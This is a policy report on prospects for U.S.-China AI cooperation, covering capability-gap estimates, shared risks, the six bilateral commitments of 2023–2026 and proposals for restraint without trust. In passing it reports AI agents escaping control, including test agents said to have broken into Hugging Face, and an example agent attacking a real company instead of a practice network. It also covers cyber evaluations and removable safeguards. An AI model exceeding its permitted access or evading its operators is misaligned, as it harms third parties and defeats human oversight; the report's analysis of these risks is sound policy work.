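# Prospects for U.S.-China cooperation on AI after 2025: declarations and restraint

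## The two countries, the risks they share and the kinds of cooperation

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each sees the other as its main rival. Their governments have also talked about the technology's dangers, first through an official channel announced in 2023 and again under 2026 agreements to hold an AI dialogue and set up a direct line for warnings of serious incidents. It is still unclear whether two rivals that distrust each other can cooperate usefully on AI, or what would determine whether they can. Cooperation is useful here if it makes an accident, attack or war that neither government wants less likely or less damaging. Talks do not necessarily achieve this. When the 2023 channel was new, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives it could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

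### How close the two countries' models are

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models either in months or in test scores, and the two measures give very different impressions.

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones usually rely on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of a model's skills) into a single scale. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so on this comparison Alibaba was about five months behind. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and that every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has been American. The scores are estimates, and the range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes the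 score of 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Most 2026 estimates of the gap are similar. CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

On some benchmarks, the best Chinese models score almost as high as the best American ones. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 percent gap on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 percent in May; DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a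 composite measure, the best American model scored 65 that autumn and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which reported those scores, said the lag might grow to nine months. It also noted that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The same gap can be measured in points or in months. If the leading models gain two points on a test in half a year, a model two points behind them is six months behind. The results also depend on when they were measured. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, and the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth,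 according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3's ability to write exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes call the result preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on this one benchmark. They also ran the American models with safeguards off, so the comparison measures what the models can do, which is more than the public versions will do.

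Estimates of China's lag in months are uncertain for two further reasons. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead. The estimates also don't separate China's own ability from what its developers learn from American models, partly by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, though it notes that evidence on distillation is scarce. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want analysts to separate the two.

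Epoch AI also estimates a gap of about four months, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Both figures measure how far open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the figures don't compare China with the United States.

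This evidence suggests that Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months in general ability and by more in cyberattack. A danger that appears in an American laboratory will therefore probably appear in a Chinese one within the year, so safety measures in only one country would leave much of the danger in place.

### The risks they share

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a developer might set an agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, to attack a practice network, and the agent might break into a real company's computers instead. The developer and the company could each be in either country. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, Anthropic,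 OpenAI and xAI backed some form of slowdown. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

Unintended escalation happens when a conflict grows through error, speed or misreading, without either government choosing it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI built to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a system advising one side's commanders could have the same fault, and automation would leave them less time to notice it.

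Misuse by criminals or terrorists is the risk with the most direct test evidence. The British and American institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Most people who download Kimi K3 also lack the hardware to run it, since Mozilla's configuration calls for 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If the pace of 2026 holds, smaller models that need less hardware will soon be as capable. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release, and CAISI points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, that users who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards however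 strong they are.

In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) recalls that Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because both thought the alternative would be catastrophic. He sees the safety of frontier models as the nearest equivalent. But he cautions that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become informants, are also useful to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to give up its own ability to do them. The two governments' shared interest is therefore limited to avoiding accidents and keeping these tools from third parties.

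### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma in 1950. With no authority above them, states arm for their own safety. Their neighbours cannot be sure why, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Under those conditions, even a state that wants only to be left alone has reason to attack first.

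AI appears to do badly on the second of Jervis's conditions, because an observer abroad cannot know whether the owner of a model that finds software flaws intends to repair them or exploit them. Experts disagree about the balance between attack and defence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles and so cancel its nuclear deterrent, but they also cite James Fearon, who holds that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. The fear could do harm even if Fearon is right, since a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act hastily in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also write that AI "escapes easy counting". Governments can count planes and missiles, but two governments can study the same model and disagree about who is ahead.

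Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She concludes from their policies that they always prefer a larger lead. The lead that would reassure Washington worries Beijing, as do the export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or model access abroad) that help preserve it.

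Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race driven by such fears: a rival may overtake, a war may start, and humans may lose control of AI because both sides cut corners on safety. Past arms races carried the first two. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and that Washington should avoid provoking it to do so. Their advice depends heavily on that judgment about China. Reassurance can ease a security dilemma, in which both sides are mainly afraid, but it does little against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, and the two cases can look the same from outside.

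### A ladder of cooperation

Cooperation between rivals comes in degrees. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest, by how far each commits a government.

| Form | What the two sides do | Trust it needs | What each side discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral action | Each makes its own systems safer, without any agreement | None | Nothing, unless it chooses to publish its rules |
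| Exchange of information | Officials or experts compare definitions, test methods and findings | A little: that the other side is not there only to collect secrets | Selected knowledge, and with it some hint of what its models can do |
| Incident warning | One government alerts the other to a serious accident | That the warning is honest and the listener will not exploit it | Its own failure, quickly, while the facts are still incomplete |
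| Declared principle | Both announce a rule that they say they will follow | Little to sign, a great deal to rely on | Nothing beyond the text |
| Negotiated limits with verification | Both accept reciprocal constraints and ways to check them | Less faith in the other's word, more in the checks | The most: for example, access to data centres or records of training runs |

Parallel action is already common. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and Chinese law requires developers to enter certain algorithms in an official registry. Each government could act without the other's consent, but it can't count on the other to continue.

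There are many proposals for exchanging information. Brookings suggested common expectations about how thoroughly armed forces test AI before they deploy it, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls for more engineers and scientists in Track II talks. These are unofficial meetings of experts who often report back to their governments. Such exchanges are difficult because a country that shares a good test for a dangerous skill also reveals something about the skill.

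Warning the other country about an incident is harder, because the government has to admit a failure to its main competitor at a particularly bad time. It also can't send a warning unless a company has noticed the failure and reported it.

The best-known declared principle is that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it in November 2024. Camp and Bachman rate it the most significant result of official talks whose outcomes were otherwise modest. The agreement did not include inspections. Negotiated limits would need inspections or some technical substitute, but establishing what a model can do or what its owner is training is harder than counting missiles.

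The ladder therefore does not rank forms of cooperation by difficulty. On paper, a declared principle binds a government more than a warning line does, but two leaders can announce a principle in an afternoon, while a warning line is useless without trained people at both ends.

### Declarations and the capacity for restraint

In this report, a declaration is a public statement of shared principle with no means of checking or enforcing it. A capacity for restraint is what a government needs to hold back from a deployment, a training run or a retaliation. It consists of time to decide, people with the authority to stop the action, information about what happened, and a communication channel that someone answers. Governments can have either a declaration or a capacity for restraint without the other.

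Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in March 2026 that the outcome depends less on grand declarations than on whether both sides keep a minimal space for rational restraint, which would require neither trust nor an end to competition. Advocates of negotiated limits want reciprocal constraints on AI that each side can verify. Both governments have said they intend to lead in AI, so any arrangement between them has to coexist with that aim.

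## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026 the American and Chinese governments made six commitments to each other on AI. Three are promises to hold talks, two are principles about human control of weapons, and one is a plan for a warning line. They signed no treaty or other joint text for any of the six. Each government usually published its own account, so readers have to compare the two to learn what the governments agreed.

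### The first talks and the long gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. Camp and Bachman say the talks were meant to address the technology's opportunities as well as its risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's China Daily report, *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024).

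The delegations issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article that compares the two governments' summaries. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The two sides also disagreed about who should write the world's rules for AI. Beijing wanted the United Nations to have the central role. Washington did not endorse that and was wary even of the words "rules" and "standards".

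The two countries sent different kinds of officials. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other technical agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the make-up of the delegations for the stall in Geneva and want both countries to pair senior officials with real technical experts.

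In November 2024 Biden and Xi held their last face-to-face meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". This implicitly rules out leaving such decisions to AI, though the quoted words do not mention it. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed the principle at leader level and in formal political language.

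The AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. The talks may have helped, but the leaders issued the statement themselves half a year later, and the Geneva delegations did not meet again.

Official talks on AI risk did not resume when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about the talks, and the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

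Unofficial contacts continued. While the presidents met, American and Chinese delegations were finishing a dialogue on the digital economy. The delegations agreed in a consensus text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone".

### How Claude Mythos revived interest

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026. A month later the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to pose comparable risks soon. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury Secretary, had already warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Carnegie thought these risks justified putting AI on the agenda for Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

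Some Chinese analysts drew a similar lesson. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos to illustrate how fast general-purpose AI was advancing and why its risks had become a global issue.

The evidence that Mythos caused the talks is circumstantial. Bessent mentioned the model's "step function jump" in power and said that Washington would discuss guardrails with China in the same television interview. But Chinese figures had asked for talks before the model appeared. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue at Davos in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February, according to AI Safety in China. Mythos therefore probably did more to change minds in Washington than in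 Beijing.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had still not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs wrote about the Chinese announcement.

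American officials loosely confirmed the plan in interviews. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he had discussed them with Xi and wanted some, but that agreeing on them was "a little hard" for two competing countries. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He also counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

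Beijing gave no agenda. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about terrorists and criminals, so Beijing shared Bessent's concern. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want a broader discussion. Before the summit he had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off.

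Some people in Washington opposed the plan because they thought a dialogue could backfire. Semafor found that the disagreement did not follow party lines. Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious. In July, after Reuters reported that the leaders would discuss AI in September, they claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026).

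Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. It took eighteen.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were to hold talks at the White House. Finance ministries do not usually run AI talks, but a senior American official explained that Bessent and the U.S. Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, already handled most business with China, according to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a summary of an Axios report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Bessent said beforehand that he wanted to discuss shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

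Neither government wanted the slowdown that some American AI companies had called for. Trump argued that it would help China catch up, and China's Foreign Ministry warned against spreading panic.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), he argued that the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other, as with any cross-border activity. Chinese state media were much vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one sentence and did not mention the mechanism.

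A day later Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed on the proposed "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视). The idea already had supporters in China. In May Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had each listed communication about AI incidents as a topic for cooperation, though neither speaks for the government.

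Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that China's Ministry of Commerce had called the New York meeting the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but the ministry meant the first dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the regular talks led by He and Bessent, which had reached their eighth round. The AI dialogue of 2026 is thus a new body with different leaders. He and Bessent are much closer counterparts than the delegation leaders of 2024 were, and both can take a proposal to their presidents within days. But both are economic officials, and their New York meeting covered AI, tariffs and rare earths in a few hours.

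Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026". They had also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents.

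Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but it published its own list a day later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of the eight items and confirms both the dialogue and the channel. This was China's first written commitment to the channel, six days after Bessent made the proposal public.

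Outside observers were cautious. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They published hours before the fact sheet appeared, but their description still holds if "formal agreement" means a text both sides signed. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) put more weight on the summit's new working groups, which they thought could keep disputes from escalating.

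### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He expected the two sides to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He cautioned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

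This agenda was broader than the one he had given in May, when he spoke mainly of keeping models from non-state actors, because testing before release also concerns what the two countries' own companies do. He added less about the incident channel. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents with its own models, but a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

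Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

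VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. But Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint written statement in Shenzhen on other subjects, including nuclear risk reduction and United Nations reform, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

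Bessent's account is plausible because Xi had said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, and the two countries had already confirmed the nuclear principle in 2024. But the account comes from one official, who was presenting the understanding as a major achievement of his president's trip. His two versions also differ in scope, since many military decisions don't involve major operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments had yet to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough.

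The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But it may require less, because a human who is only "involved" in a decision might just approve what a machine recommends, whereas one who controls the decision can refuse.

### The six commitments compared

| Date | Commitment | U.S. wording | Chinese wording | In writing? | What it obliges anyone to do |
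|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hold talks on AI | Formal talks on AI's risks and opportunities | A consensus that the two leaders reached in San Francisco | Yes, in each side's own summary | Meet. The Geneva session of May 2024 met this |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons" | The same principle, confirmed at leader level | Yes, in official summit summaries | Keep the decision with a human. No definition of control and no inspections |
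| May 2026 | Resume talks on AI | No formal announcement at first. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | The leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" | At first only by Beijing | Meet, with no date or agenda |
| 25–26 September 2026 | AI dialogue | The countries "established" an SI Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026" | Yes, in two separate texts | Exchange views at least once more |
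| 25–26 September 2026 | Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Yes, in two separate texts | Set up a channel, with no deadline. No duty to report any incident |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Bessent: no major military operation "without a human being involved" | No published text | No | Nothing definite, since neither side has defined the terms |

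An agreement between states is legally binding when they intend it to be. Fact sheets, summit summaries and television interviews are poor evidence of that intention, so all six are best read as political commitments. Either government could abandon one without breaking a treaty, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation. Outsiders can look for evidence that four of the six, the promises of talks and the channel, are being kept, such as a meeting or a working line. They cannot check the two principles on weapons in this way because they cannot see who takes a military decision.

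The most visible difference between the two accounts is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's list does not mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The White House plainly means the same technology, so the difference may be harmless in conversation, but it could cause trouble in a warning system. A channel only for incidents with superintelligence in the researchers' usual sense would rarely, if ever, be used, while one for "AI incidents" could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a runaway cyberattack. The officials who set up the line will have to define for themselves which incidents it covers.

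The other differences are smaller. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. The words "next exchange" in both texts suggest that the governments count the New York meeting as the first session. The American deadline, "by November", is looser than the Chinese "in November", and this difference became relevant once November arrived.

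### The November session and the Miami summit

The date given for the next session, 27 November, comes from a single report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The report described the preparations as part of the trade consultation mechanism and said the two teams had discussed the agenda and the list of participants online and in person.

By 4 December, a week after that date, no report had appeared that the session had met, and no participants or results had been announced. Officials may have met without publicity. But China's Ministry of Commerce had just publicised a meeting of a new U.S.-China working group on agriculture, held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The ministry announced that meeting the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, although the group had no specific agreement to report. An AI session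 led by a vice-premier and a Treasury Secretary would probably have received at least as much attention, so it seems more likely that the session was postponed or held at a low level.

The governments could also say they kept their promise in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' November meeting in the city, and Bessent had said senior officials would discuss AI there. On that reading, the dialogue met the deadline. But the only result anyone has described is the unwritten understanding on military decisions. Nothing public shows progress on model testing or the incident channel, the two subjects Bessent had emphasised nine days earlier.

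Trade relations worsened the same week. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). No source links the tariff to the fate of the AI session. Still, He and Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so a trade dispute can easily leave them less time and goodwill for AI.

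Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Reports on the preparations dealt mostly with trade and military contacts. The trade truce was to expire on 10 January 2027. The two armed forces were still working on a memorandum on crisis communication and accident prevention, which Beijing had promised "as soon as possible" in its September list. The Korea Times reported that progress had been slow because officials in the American administration disagreed about it. As of 4 December, neither government had announced a new date for the AI dialogue or the opening of the incident channel.

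## The case for limited restraint without trust

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), published *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* on 2 March 2026, about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. Xiao (2026) asks whether the United States and China can still cooperate meaningfully despite their deep distrust of each other, and cautiously concludes that they can, as long as their aims are modest.

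### From shared risks to a "minimal space for rationality"

The argument starts from risks that cross borders. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that when an AI system escapes control, the damage often spreads beyond national borders and alliances. She thinks both countries already recognise several such dangers, including loss of control over military AI, misuse of generative models and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. She also cites an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. She points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them.

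But the two governments may rate these dangers differently. Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, sorts AI risks by severity and by how easily people can identify them. Qi expects countries that judge the same risk differently to differ in their precautions and their willingness to cooperate, which makes friction more likely. A shared danger also calls for cooperation only if the two countries can't deal with it separately.

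Shared fears have rarely led the United States and China to work together. Xiao says this is because each government judges a proposal politically, asking "Does it advantage the other side?", before it considers the merits. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defend safety talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

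AI deepens the suspicion because outsiders cannot easily verify what a government intends to do with an opaque and fast-changing system. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao fears that governments will misread accidents, which could do more harm than the accidents themselves. A malfunction can look like a coordinated attack, and because AI systems act quickly, officials have less time to find out which it was. If a faulty AI agent shut down part of a power grid, for instance, the grid's operators would at first be unable to tell whether a foreign army had sent it.

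Greater trust would help, but Xiao considers strategic trust on AI unrealistic under present conditions. In her account, Washington sees China's AI as a systemic challenge, while many in China see American talk of security as cover for containment. Semafor found that even Americans who supported a dialogue were wary of trusting China. Cooperation therefore has to work between governments that suspect each other's motives, and Xiao wants it to make miscalculation less likely without trying to create trust. She suggests five kinds of exchange:

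- information about failures and accidents in AI systems
- baseline safety principles for high-risk uses
- technical discussions of how people misuse models
- communication channels for times of crisis
- notices of risk through international bodies

The items on Xiao's list require different amounts of trust. An engineer who learns of a new way to get around a model's safeguards can test it on a model at home, so the information is useful even if it comes from a rival. It is much harder to check whether the other side follows a safety principle. Unless someone can confirm that it does, the principle is only a declaration, so Xiao's list includes some of the declarations she wants the two governments to rely on less.

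Xiao concludes that the prospects for cooperation depend "less on grand political declarations" than on whether both sides are willing to preserve "a minimal space for rationality" and so avoid unintended escalation or loss of control. The weakest step in her argument is the claim that narrow exchanges make miscalculation less likely. She cites Herz's security dilemma, but the dilemma doesn't show that talking helps. She also says that history repeatedly shows the value of even minimal communication, but the March essay gives no examples. The obvious ones are the Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements she mentions in *Beyond the AI Race*, but their record is mixed enough to need separate examination.

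### Four related proposals

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at CISS, also builds his agenda on risk. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) hopes the two countries will see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He would begin with common ways to classify and assess dangers such as loss of control, help for terrorists and deepfakes. On military matters, he prefers to build on the 2024 nuclear principle by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He also wants the two countries to discuss unemployment, climate forecasting and public health, so his agenda is much wider than Xiao's March agenda.

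Liu Chong proposed a minimum framework shortly after the September summit. He heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean news agency Newspim, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says he wants a system of risk management that would survive even if competition grew fiercer. Governments, companies and researchers would develop a common vocabulary and agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when a growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share core technology or copy the other's industrial policy.

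Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asks for less agreement than either of them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its systems safer because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Talks spread good methods, such as tests of whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator, and let each side see what precautions the other is taking. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

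Sheehan calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". An American official can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. The Americans would gain confidence in their counterparts' understanding without trusting their intentions. This distinction is sensible, though Sheehan accepts that officials who understand a risk may still not act on it.

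MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings based on Sheehan's idea of parallel action. Technical experts from government agencies would compare how they test models and how they reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would take a step in exchange for one by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the 2024 nuclear statement in the same way. In their view, each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy.

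All these writers expect competition to continue, and none of them asks for a treaty as a first step. Kyle Chan takes a similar view in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a paired interview from Brookings (Hass and Chan), where he says that practical steps don't require broad trust. He does want common guidelines, even nonbinding ones, for releasing frontier models, because criminals would otherwise look for whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. He calls this "safety arbitrage", and it is a real difficulty for purely parallel action.

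### Red lines and the people in the room

The sharpest disagreement concerns red lines, agreed limits that neither side may cross. Sun thinks a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, partly because AI may bring benefits there. He wants experts to divide nuclear decisions into steps, identify the risk at each and find limits that both sides can accept. Liu doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology changes so fast. He prefers a system whose responses grow with the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". Sheehan treats any binding agreement as a bonus.

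Views within CICIR differ. Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that military uses of AI must have limits and that a multilateral framework could cap the intensity of competition or set red lines for it. Much like Xiao, Li also favours joint exercises on extreme scenarios and notification of major incidents.

Sun and Liu disagree partly because Sun is mostly discussing red lines for acts, while Liu is mostly discussing red lines for skills. The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is a single act, and two governments can say in advance that no machine may make it. A model's skill at hacking or biology grows gradually, so any fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary and may be out of date within months. Even Liu wants shared criteria for when a developer should stop training, and these would amount to a red line that experts revise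 as they learn more.

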